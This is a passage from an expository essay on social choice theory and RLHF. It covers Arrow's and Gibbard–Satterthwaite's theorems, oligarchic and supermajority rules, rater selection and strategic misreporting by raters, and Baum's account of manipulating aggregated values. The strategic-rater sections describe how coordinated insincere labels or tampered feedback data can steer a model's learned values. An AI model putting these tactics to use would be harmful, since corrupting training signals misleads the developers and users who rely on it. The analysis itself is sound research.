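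This doesn't get around the theorem for real populations, because they are finite. Any rule for eight billion people that meets Arrow's other conditions has a dictator, just as a rule for three people does. The continuous model avoids a dictator only because it allows groups of voters to be split endlessly.

The rules that exist in infinite populations are also of little practical use. Eastaugh explains that proving that they always exist requires a form of the axiom of choice in addition to the standard axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Suppose people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every odd-numbered person prefers A to B while every even-numbered person prefers B to A. The rule has to side with one half, and there is no obvious reason to count either half as larger. H. Reiju Mihara proved that if the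 possible groups are all the sets of people that a computer program could pick out, no computer could carry out a rule without a dictator. Eastaugh gives an exception where every possible group either is finite or leaves out only finitely many people. The rule can then follow whatever all but finitely many people prefer.

Kirman and Sondermann's result covers only rules that meet unanimity and independence and always give a consistent ranking, so it does not imply that power tends to concentrate as real electorates grow. Under majority rule, no group with less than half of the population is decisive, however large the population gets. The tiny decisive groups in the result need not resemble an elite, since their members may have nothing in common except that the rule favours them, and may not know that it does.

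### Oligarchies

One way to avoid a dictator is to ask for less than a full ranking. In a full ranking, transitivity applies to ties as well as to strict preferences, so if A ties with B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Real judgements often break this requirement. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between coffee with one and two spoonfuls of sugar, or between two and three, but still prefer one spoonful to three.

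Suppose then that only strict preferences must be transitive. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, but ties need not carry over. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. The same year, Allan Gibbard showed that it leads only to what he called liberum veto oligarchies, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. An oligarchy is a group, possibly with a single member (a dictator), that is decisive when its members agree. Each member also has a veto, so the rule never puts A above B if any member prefers B to A.

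The three-group example shows where the proof of Arrow's theorem breaks down. Suppose again that the 75 are decisive, so that B ranks above C. The 45 want B above A, and the 30 want A above C. Previously, one of these two groups had to get its way. Now the rule can declare A tied with both B and C, so neither group gets its way on its own.

The rest of the argument uses only strict preferences, so it still holds. The people who belong to every decisive group, the oligarchs, are therefore still decisive together, but there may now be many of them. Each oligarch also has a veto. If the rule puts A above B, the people who prefer A to B have won against everyone else, so they are a decisive group. Every oligarch belongs to that group and so must prefer A to B.

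In the three-group example, the result depends on who the oligarchs are:

| Oligarchs | Strict collective preferences | Unbeaten options |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 30 | A above B, B above C, A above C | A |
| The 30 and the 45 | B above C | A and B |
| The 30 and the 25 | A above B | A and C |
| The 45 and the 25 | C above A | B and C |
| All 100 | None | A, B and C |

There has to be at least one oligarch, so if the rule treats everyone alike, everyone is an oligarch and has a veto. The rule then puts one option above another only when all 100 people agree, and in this example they agree on nothing.

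Eisermann reached the same result from different assumptions. He kept transitivity for ties but allowed the rule to leave two options uncompared, which differs from judging them equally good. The smallest decisive group can then be any set of people, each with a veto. Requiring the rule to compare every pair shrinks that set to one person. He describes the choice as a dilemma between equity and efficiency, because a small oligarchy excludes most people while a large one often reaches no conclusion. A chatbot still has to respond when the oligarchs are deadlocked, so whoever sets its default behaviour decides those cases.

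### Supermajorities

A weaker demand is that strict collective preferences never form a cycle, even if they are not transitive. This guarantees that at least one option is unbeaten when the list of options is finite. It also allows rules that treat everybody alike and give nobody a veto.

The simplest is a supermajority rule, which puts one option above another only if more than a certain share of people prefer it. With m options, a threshold of more than (m − 1)/m rules out cycles. If there were a cycle, more than (m − 1)/m of the people would support each step, so fewer than 1/m would oppose it. The cycle has at most m steps, so the opponents of all the steps would add up to less than the whole population. At least one person would then support every step, which is impossible because an individual's ranking cannot contain a cycle.

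With three options, the threshold is more than two thirds, or at least 67 votes out of 100. In the three-group example, B beats C with 75 votes and C beats A with 70, but the 55 votes for A over B are no longer enough. B is the only unbeaten option. The effect of other thresholds is as follows:

| Votes needed | Strict collective preferences | Unbeaten options |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 55 | A above B, B above C, C above A | None |
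| 56 to 70 | B above C, C above A | B |
| 71 to 75 | B above C | A and B |
| 76 or more | None | A, B and C |

A threshold of 56 would have broken this cycle. But a threshold chosen before anyone knows the preferences has to prevent cycles even in the worst case, which is three equal groups. With 33 people in each, every majority in the cycle is exactly two thirds of the 99 votes, so the rule must require more than two thirds, because "at least two thirds" would still allow the cycle.

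When B is the only unbeaten option, the collective preferences are still not transitive. The rule puts B above C and C above A, but it does not put B above A, because only 45 people prefer B to A. Gibbard's result therefore doesn't apply, and there doesn't have to be an oligarchy.

The threshold needed to rule out cycles rises with the number of options. Adding a fourth option to the example raises it to more than 75 votes, and none of the preferences among A, B and C is then strong enough, whatever people think of the new option. With ten options the threshold is more than 90%. With 100 options it is more than 99%, which in a population of 100 means everyone. A chatbot could give far more than 100 different answers, so in principle a threshold that rules out cycles gives each person a veto. Grouping answers into a few broad types, as in the example, keeps the threshold lower, but someone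 has to choose the types.

In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura generalised this to any rule defined by which groups win. A rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. If there are fewer options than this number, there is always an unbeaten option; otherwise, some set of individual rankings produces a cycle.

For majority rule the number is three, except when there are exactly four voters. The majorities of 55, 75 and 70 in the example show why. Any two overlap, but nobody belongs to all three. For a rule that needs q votes out of n, the number is n/(n − q), rounded up. With 67 votes out of 100, this is 100/33, which rounds up to four, so the rule is safe for three options. With 76 votes, it is 100/24, which rounds up to five.

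If somebody belongs to every winning group, there can be no cycles however many options there are, which is why oligarchies avoid them. A rule that gives nobody a veto and always declares a winner when the population splits into two camps has a Nakamura number of at most three. Ruling out cycles among three or more options therefore requires accepting either vetoes or ties.

### Rules that give up independence

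Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that satisfy unanimity and independence and give a consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. Some rules avoid the theorem because they don't have to handle every combination. Majority voting, for example, can work well if people's rankings follow certain patterns. Unanimity also has critics, because Sen showed that it can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves. The Borda rule, which standard reward-model training approximates, violates independence.

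Borda has no dictator. With three options, each person who prefers B to C gives B at least one more point than C, and each person who prefers C gives C at most two more points than B. A group is therefore certain to get B above C only if it has more than twice as many members as there are people outside it, or at least 67 people out of 100. With m options, the required share is more than (m − 1)/m. A supermajority rule needs the same threshold to rule out cycles, but Borda gives a full ranking even when no group is that large.

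The 75 people who prefer B to C are therefore decisive under Borda as well, but the argument that they contain a smaller decisive group fails. In the original profile, Borda puts B above A although only the 45 prefer it. That single win would make the 45 decisive under Arrow's conditions, but not under Borda. They won partly because they ranked A last, and when they moved C from second place to third, A overtook B.

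Whether this is a defect depends on whether people's views of C are relevant to the choice between A and B. Arrow argued that a rule should rely only on observable preferences, and that preferences about unavailable options cannot be observed. But independence also excludes preferences about available options. Gerry Mackie's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the American presidential election of 2000. Independence requires the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

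In the three-group example, the 45 at first preferred silence to a stance on abortion, but later preferred a stance to silence. It seems reasonable to infer that their objection to a stance had weakened, but a rule that meets independence cannot use that evidence. Arrow also excluded direct measures of how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a remark that his theorem shows the impossibility of "trying to do too much with too little information".

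There are also good arguments for independence. Iain McLean argues that rules without it are easy to manipulate. Under Borda, for example, a voter can help a favourite by insincerely ranking its strongest rival last. The number of places between two options in someone's ranking is also a poor measure of how strongly that person prefers one to the other, since it depends on what else is on the list. Someone who mildly prefers B to A gives B one more point than A if they are the only options, but nine more if the list includes eight others that this person ranks between them.

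## Does Arrow's theorem apply to AI training, and who can control the result?

Mishra (2023) argues that Arrow's theorem limits what RLHF can achieve. He treats the raters as voters and the model's outputs as options, and he assumes the best case, in which the raters perfectly represent the model's users. Even then, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must let one rater decide. He concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train an AI system through RLHF while treating every rater equally. He wants developers to publish their voting rules in model cards, the documents that describe a model's properties, or, preferably, agree on one rule.

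### What the theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem applies to raters' rankings of outputs, as it does to any other rankings, but Mishra's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Arrow's conditions don't require a rule to treat everyone equally, and many rules do, including Borda, Copeland and plurality. Mishra notes in a footnote that Arrow's ban on dictators guarantees little, since a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy it. There is no unique democratic rule because there are many, and they can pick different winners, as they do for his groups of 30, 45 and 25.

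The theorem also doesn't show that a trained model has a dictator, because RLHF, like the Borda rule it approximates, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) supports this with an example in which adding a third option reverses RLHF's ranking of the other two, although Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's preferences, not in the set of options.

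Conitzer and colleagues read the theorem as a reason to give up independence. If a rule uses only rankings, they say, it can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by letting people's views of other options affect the choice between A and B. They mention Mishra's paper in a single footnote, then discuss which rule to use. In their proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the jurors' rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. In the basic version of RLHF they describe, one person ranks the answers to each prompt, so that person's ranking is the only direct evidence about that prompt. This concentration of influence is unrelated to Arrow's theorem.

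Other work has asked which of Arrow's assumptions are responsible for the impossibility. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends the theorem to rules that use only a sample of people and issues, which is closer to a reward model's situation. It finds that the impossibility holds exactly when the issues have a cyclic structure, so the result depends on what people are voting about. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) attributes the impossibility to the often hidden assumption that a rule uses only rankings. Rules without a dictator become possible if they can use measures of welfare that are comparable between people.

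Mishra's second argument is based on Amartya Sen's theorem that unanimity can conflict with individual rights. Suppose a model can say that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that the matter is complicated. Rater 1 prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". Rater 2 prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". Mishra lets the first rater decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated", and wrongly says that the result is inconsistent. Ranking "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" third is consistent with both decisions and with the raters' only shared preference, for "complicated" over "fascist".

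Sen's own example does produce a conflict. A prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides only about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. The conflict arises because each cares about what the other reads, and something similar could happen if people care how a chatbot answers other users. Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict, so it does not establish Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

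### Choosing the raters, the instructions and the comparisons

A developer can strongly influence the result without any dictator, for example by choosing the raters. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that when OpenAI recruited people to label data for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, one of its four selection criteria was agreement with its own researchers. Mishra adds that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because labour there was cheap. These facts are several years old and may not describe current practice.

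Whether such selection is a problem depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide. Choosing people who agree with the researchers makes sense if they stand in for the researchers, but not if the company says the public decided.

Small differences in recruitment can change the result. Suppose 34 raters, instead of 25, want the chatbot to stay silent on abortion, and the other two groups shrink proportionally, to 26 and 40. The Borda scores become 86 for A, 106 for B and 108 for C, so the chatbot's default changes from setting out both sides to declining to discuss abortion.

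The instructions given to raters also matter. Anthropic has said that it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In another public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, raters said which answer they preferred overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to rank a list of principles. The helpfulness ranking put 25.6% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the overall ranking, and the safety ranking 32.1%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs.

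Even with fixed raters and instructions, the choice of comparisons can decide the winner. In the three-group example, suppose the developer collects labels for only two of the three pairs. These votes contain no cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly:

| Pair left out | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

Any of the three options can therefore come first. If the comparison between A and C is missing, the model predicts that 79% of people prefer A to C, but only 30% do. Real datasets leave out nearly all possible pairs. Sampling near-copies of an answer can also change the winner.

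### Conflicting principles and discarded labels

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that written principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify which should give way in a borderline case. Raters have to decide, and if they repeatedly favour one, they create an order of priority that the official list doesn't contain.

Buyl and colleagues measured how much latitude raters have. They took 21 principles from a separate project and asked GPT-4o which of two answers better followed each one, or whether neither did. In 80–85% of pairs, no two principles favoured different answers. In the other 15–20%, at least two principles conflicted. When this happened, raters of Anthropic's harmlessness data tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful and protecting free speech.

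When the principles did not conflict, the raters still chose the answer that the principles opposed in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF's overall labels. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had asked the raters to apply these 21 principles, and the count includes cases in which only one principle favoured either answer. The count also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it was judging its own choices.

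It is also unclear how far the raters' priorities carry over to the finished chatbot. On Anthropic's data, reward models trained on the raters' labels ordered 14.3% and 20.5% of the pairs of principles differently from the raters. The two language models that Buyl and colleagues then trained with those reward models ordered 71.2% and 43.9% of the pairs differently, compared with 69.0% and 39.1% before this training, so it had not brought them closer to the raters. However, Buyl and colleagues measured this by asking the language models to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices may not reflect the answers the models write themselves.

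When a language model applies the principles, whoever writes the list makes these decisions. In the version of Constitutional AI that Anthropic described publicly, the model uses one randomly drawn principle each time it compares two answers. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, three differently worded principles about politeness will together be used three times as often as one about honesty. Near-copies in the list therefore cause a problem like the one caused by near-copies among answers.

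A developer can also decide whose labels to discard. Raters who contradict themselves may have no real preference, so there is a good case for leaving them out. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that inconsistent raters also differ systematically from the others in their judgements. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Whoever sets the cutoff for inconsistency therefore affects what the model learns to treat as harmful.

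*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing ordinary users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and giving more weight to the labels of users who choose the better model's answers. This is sensible for arithmetic, but if the better model also tends to set out both sides of the abortion debate, the method will treat users who want a straight answer as poor judges and give their labels less weight. Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers who can "correct" feedback could use that power to remove views they find inconvenient.

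Mishra's proposal to publish the voting rule would therefore reveal only part of what determines the result. In the examples above, every rater has one vote and the rule never changes. An outsider would also need to know who the raters were, what instructions they received, which answers they compared and whose labels the developer threw out. Buyl and colleagues want model cards to report how raters used their discretion, which would provide some of this information.

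### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Raters can also try to control the result by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this can work under almost any voting rule. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, any ranking is allowed, and at least three options can win. Then either the rule always picks one particular person's favourite, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by lying. A rule that nobody can exploit in this way is called strategyproof.

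The proof builds on Arrow's. Given a rule for picking winners, we can construct a ranking by taking two options at a time, moving both to the top of everybody's list, and seeing which one wins. If nobody can ever gain by lying, the resulting ranking satisfies independence. It also satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so it has a dictator, and so does the original rule. A rule that avoids a dictator by giving up independence therefore sometimes lets people gain by lying.

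Instant runoff shows how this works. It picks A in the three-group example, so the 45 people who rank B, C, A get their last choice. But they can do better if some or all of them pretend that C is their favourite:

| Number of the 45 who rank C first | First choices for A, B and C | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 45, 25 | A |
| 10 | 30, 35, 35 | B |
| 45 | 30, 0, 70 | C |

If all 45 switch, C wins outright and they get their second choice instead of their last. If ten switch, A drops out first, its 30 votes go to B, and B, the ten's real favourite, beats C by 65 to 35. The tactic works for any number from 6 to 14, but with 16 or more, B drops out and C wins. The group therefore needs to coordinate and to have a good idea of how everybody else will vote.

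Under Borda, no group in this example can gain by lying on its own. The 45 already have their favourite, and neither of the other groups can give an option it prefers to B enough points to win. But the 30 and the 25 all prefer A to B, and they can make A win by lying together. If all 55 rank the options A, C, B, then A gets 110 points, C gets 100 and B gets 90. The 30 have to pretend to prefer silence (C) to a balanced answer (B), and the 25 have to pretend to prefer a stance (A) to silence.

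Some rules are strategyproof because what people can express or want is limited. Conitzer and colleagues describe three raters who score an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer uses the average, the third rater can lower the score from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median, the score stays at 6 however low she rates the answer. The median prevents this manipulation as long as she only wants the final score to be as close as possible to the one she thinks the answer deserves.

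### Strategic raters in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what raters could gain by lying in RLHF. They assumed that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that a strategic rater labels every comparison as if her weights were different. They proved that two existing methods for combining diverse raters are not strategyproof.

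Their example has two raters and two possible responses. The feature names here are added for illustration:

| | Directness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response Y | 0.75 | 0 |

One rater cares only about directness and the other only about caution. If both report their preferences honestly, X gives a total reward of 1 and Y gives 0.75, so the method chooses X. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes directness, X's apparent total falls to 0.5, below Y's 0.75, and the method chooses Y. Her actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the actual total falls from 1 to 0.75.

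Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under one of the two methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, no matter how many other raters there are. She exaggerates her preference on a feature that makes no difference to anyone, including her, so no honest labels offset hers.

Preventing lies altogether also severely limits the total reward a training method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters, however much data it has. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater gives a poor total reward if everyone else wants the opposite,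 and so does choosing between two fixed options if both are nearly worthless.

The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the chatbot behaviour that does best under the worst plausible errors in the estimates. As each rater labels more comparisons, what a rater can gain by lying shrinks towards zero. With enough raters and comparisons, the total reward approaches the best possible.

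These guarantees also require many comparisons from every rater. One term in the method's error bound is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of comparisons each rater labels. Keeping that term constant while doubling the number of raters takes four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The proof also assumes that developers can adjust the features independently, which is often false. For example, an answer cannot both argue that abortion is wrong and be perfectly balanced. The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 raters mildly dislike a feature and 49 badly want it, the median matches the preference of the 51, even if including the feature would give a higher total reward. The proof that the method approaches the highest total reward relies on the median being close to the average.

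Raters may have less power than this suggests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that, in the limit where raters can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue separately. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when people can rank the options in any order. In the three-group example, the options don't separate into issues, and lying about which answer they preferred was enough for the 55 to change the result.

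These results are all theoretical, so they don't show how often raters lie. A paid rater who sees a few hundred unrelated pairs has little reason to lie and little idea how others will vote. An organised campaign among a chatbot's users could have a reason to lie and a better idea of how others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to lie when they know less about other votes or the voting rule, but they compare relying on this to relying on secrecy for computer security. Anyone able to alter the feedback data after collection could change the result without persuading any raters, so developers have to keep the data secure.

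An and Du describe another approach, used mostly for auctions, in which designers train the rule itself and penalise it whenever a search finds a participant who could gain by lying. But a weak search misses some profitable lies, so a rule that looks safe in training may fail against more determined participants.

### Manipulating society's values

A person who wants to change an AI system's values could also try to change the values it aggregates. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that researchers have focused too much on dishonest voting. He counts as manipulation anything that changes society's combined values in the manipulator's favour, and identifies three places where it can happen: standing (who counts), measurement (how the system learns people's values), and aggregation (how it combines them).

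Designers can manipulate the result by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or weighting the answers in their own favor, as politicians do when they draw electoral districts to suit themselves. Baum also describes a more worrying case that is harder to detect. Questions such as whether strongly held views should count for more have several defensible answers, so a designer can work out which one leads to the result she wants, then defend it on principle. Baum compares this to authoritarian governments that hold elections to look legitimate.

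Outsiders can change the result without changing the system's design, by changing the population whose values it counts. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everybody alive, and a rival country with a stronger army kills that country's people so that the system will follow the values of the rival's people. He thinks this is conceivable only for very powerful systems. But he argues that past violence has already had a similar effect, because the killing of Indigenous peoples in the Americas and elsewhere left fewer people with their values to be counted. If the values of AI systems are ever counted too, somebody could win the vote by making many copies of a system that shares their values.

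Not all such influence is bad. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and so does honest argument. Baum therefore says that designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and suggests three tests. A manipulation could be judged by society's existing collective decisions, by whether it makes the system better or worse at deciding who counts and how, or by an independent ethical theory. If only living adults count, killing some of them doesn't violate the system's rules about who counts, so the objection has to come from one of the other tests.

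Baum argues that society's combined values cannot supply this standard, because the standard helps determine what those values are. The same circularity affects democracies, whose first voters could not vote on who was allowed to vote. Voting can still be useful, but designers have to make some decisions about values before they count anyone's. Baum says they could instead choose an ethical framework that doesn't depend on society's values. Nobody would then gain by manipulating the count, though people would still have reason to lobby the designers.

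## When do restricted preferences make majority rule reliable?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must produce a result for every possible profile. Arrow defended this condition by arguing that if we know nothing about people's tastes when we choose a rule, it has to work for whatever tastes they turn out to have. But sometimes we do know something about their tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, each of whom cares only about the size of their own slice. A rule for this group doesn't need to handle a preference for a smaller slice.

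The preference domain is the set of rankings that theorists allow for. Giving up the unrestricted domain means assuming that people will not hold certain rankings or combinations of rankings. If they do, the rule's guarantees no longer apply.

Some realistic assumptions about preferences don't make majority rule reliable. Suppose three selfish people vote on how to divide a pie. A split of 60%, 40% and 0% loses to one of 0%, 60% and 40%, because the second and third people both gain. That split loses to 40%, 0% and 60%, which the first and third people prefer, and this one loses to the original. The majorities form a cycle even though we know exactly what each person wants.

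### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black found a more useful restriction in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible, while Baby likes it warm, then hot, then cold. Their favourites differ, but their preferences are all single-peaked on the line from cold to hot.

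The definition rules out ranking the middle one of any three options last. It doesn't restrict how people compare options on opposite sides of their favourite, so another bear who likes warm porridge best could prefer cold to hot.

This is why no ordering makes the three-group example single-peaked. Whichever option we put in the middle of the line, some people rank it last. 45 people put A last, 25 put B last and 30 put C last.

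Suppose the 25 people who rank C, A, B switch to C, B, A. They still want the chatbot to stay out of the abortion debate, but if it has to speak, they would rather it set out both sides than take a stance. Everyone's preferences then fit a line from taking a stance (A) through setting out both sides (B) to declining (C).

| Contest | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 30 to 70 |
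| B against C | 75 to 25 | 75 to 25 |
| C against A | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 |

B now beats both rivals and C beats A, so there is no cycle. Six of the 25 would have been enough, since B would then beat A by 51 to 49. Single-peakedness guarantees that there is no cycle, but majority rule can also work when some people's preferences aren't single-peaked.

### Why the median favourite wins

Suppose 101 people with single-peaked preferences are lined up from left to right by their favourite options. The 51st person is the median voter, and we call her favourite M.

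The median voter and the 50 people to her left all have favourites at M or to the left of it. Moving right from any of those favourites, we reach M before any rival to the right of M, so all 51 people prefer M to that rival. The same argument works for a rival to the left, using the median voter and the 50 people to her right. M therefore beats every rival, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

Removing M leaves options that still lie on a line, and everyone's preferences over them are still single-peaked, so the new median favourite beats every other remaining option. It ranks second, and repeating this step gives the rest of the ranking. Each option beats all those below it, so the majority ranking is transitive.

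With an even number of people, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. Suppose one person ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked if C is in the middle. A ties with B and B ties with C, so Arrow's conditions require A to tie with C, but both people prefer C to A. One remedy is to add a "phantom" voter, a fixed extra ranking that is single-peaked on the same ordering and makes the number of voters odd.

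With an odd number of voters and a reasonably varied single-peaked domain, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. The step in his proof that finds a smaller decisive group inside a larger one needs a profile like the three-group example, and such a profile never occurs on a single-peaked domain.

Even when preferences are single-peaked, RLHF may not pick the median favourite. This happened in the earlier example with groups of 55 and 45, where the Borda rule did not pick the median favourite, A. Training on majority labels would do better here, because Copeland's rule reproduces the majority ranking whenever there are no cycles or ties.

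### Other patterns that prevent cycles

In 1966 Amartya Sen found a broader condition called value restriction. It requires that every set of three options include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peakedness is the special case where nobody ranks the middle option last.

To see why this works, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one member, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks the options A, B, C. In the same way, somebody ranks them B, C, A, and somebody else C, A, B. Together, these three people put every option in every position, which value restriction doesn't allow.

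Three options have six possible rankings, and each such condition removes two, leaving four. Li (2025), in *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains*, lists the three types of domain that result, which theorists call never-bottom, never-middle and never-top. Each of them can repair the three-group example if one group swaps two neighbouring options in its ranking:

| Condition | Change | Majority ranking |
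|---|---|---|
| B is never last | The 25 switch to C, B, A | B, C, A |
| C is never in the middle | The 45 switch to B, A, C | A, B, C |
| B is never first | The 45 switch to C, B, A | C, A, B |

The condition on C makes sense if people first decide whether the chatbot should discuss abortion at all. Those who want it to discuss the topic rank silence last, and everyone else ranks silence first. Economists call such preferences group-separable because everyone divides the options into the same groups before choosing within them.

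Imposing any of these conditions removes the cycle, but each one gives a different winner. A developer who assumed one of them and changed the rankings that didn't fit, as if they were mistakes, would be choosing the chatbot's answer.

The problem also has a geometric interpretation. The six rankings can be arranged in a ring so that neighbours differ by one swap: ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB. The three groups in the example are equally spaced around the ring, so there is no natural midpoint between them. The four single-peaked rankings, from ABC to CBA, form an arc with two ends and therefore a middle.

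In *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, Fang (2026) studies rules that treat everyone alike and adopt any ranking that everyone shares. The rules must also never create or reverse a strict collective preference when people soften strict preferences into ties. Fang proves that such a rule can exist only if every connected piece of the domain is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point without tearing. An arc is contractible, but a ring is not. Fang leaves open whether this condition is enough to guarantee that such a rule exists.

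Another restriction, single-crossing, puts the people, rather than the options, on a line. For any two options, some point on the line must separate everyone who prefers the first from everyone who prefers the second. The repaired example fits if we line up the 30, then the 45, then the 25. Along this line, support shifts once from A to B, once from A to C and once from B to C.

With an odd number of people, the median person then agrees with the majority on every pair, because her side of the dividing point always contains more than half the people. The majority ranking is therefore the same as hers. Single-peakedness guarantees only that the median voter gets her favourite, and majorities may disagree with her about the other options.

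Researchers can sometimes check for these patterns. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a fast algorithm that finds a suitable line for a set of rankings or shows that none exists. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies similar checks to AI benchmarks, treating each performance measure as a voter that ranks the models. In one of its examples, three measures each favour a different model, but the rankings are single-peaked, so majority voting produces a consistent order. These checks cover only the rankings already collected, and rankings from new raters or prompts might not fit the same pattern.

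### How many rankings the restrictions allow

Single-peakedness on a given line of n options allows 2^(n−1) rankings. They can be counted by filling in a ranking from the bottom up. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, because a single-peaked ranking never puts a middle option last. With that option removed, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what remains. There are two choices at each of n − 1 steps, and the one option left takes first place.

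For decades, some mathematicians conjectured that no domain without cycles could be larger than this, but they were wrong. A Condorcet domain is any set of rankings that always gives a transitive majority ranking when an odd number of people choose from it. Sen's condition on each group of three options identifies exactly these sets. The largest ones grow like this:

| Options | All rankings | Single-peaked | Largest Condorcet domain |
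|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 |

With eight options, even the largest Condorcet domain allows only one in 180 of the possible rankings. Single-crossing is stricter and allows at most 29 different rankings, because each of the 28 pairs of options can change order only once along the line of people.

According to Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, the exact maximum size of a Condorcet domain is unknown for more than eight options. They used a supercomputer to find the largest known domains for 9 to 20 options, and showed that the maximum for n options grows at least as fast as about 2.198^n. It also grows no faster than c^n for some constant c, while the number of possible rankings eventually outgrows any such power. The share of all rankings that a Condorcet domain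 can contain therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows.

The number of rankings in a domain is an imperfect measure of how much freedom it gives people. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the average number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn a random ranking into the closest one in the domain. By this measure, the domain with 224 rankings covers the possible rankings less well than some group-separable domains with 128.

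These figures also treat all rankings as equally likely, but people's actual rankings usually have some structure. For example, almost nobody who wants a tax rate of 20% would rank 50% second and 25% last. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections.

If we need only a winner, not a full ranking, the restriction can be much looser. Suppose a chatbot could argue that abortion is wrong, argue that it is acceptable, decline to discuss it, or present both sides. If everyone ranks "both sides" first or second, the only people who prefer another option to it are those who rank that option first. "Both sides" therefore wins every head-to-head vote unless more than half of the people share another favourite, in which case that favourite wins.

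The remaining options can still form a cycle below the winner. This is a case of preferences that are single-peaked on a tree, where the options branch out from a centre instead of lying on a line. Faliszewski and colleagues found that, as the number of options grows, domains of this type can cover the possible rankings about as well as an unrestricted domain.

### Median rules that nobody can game

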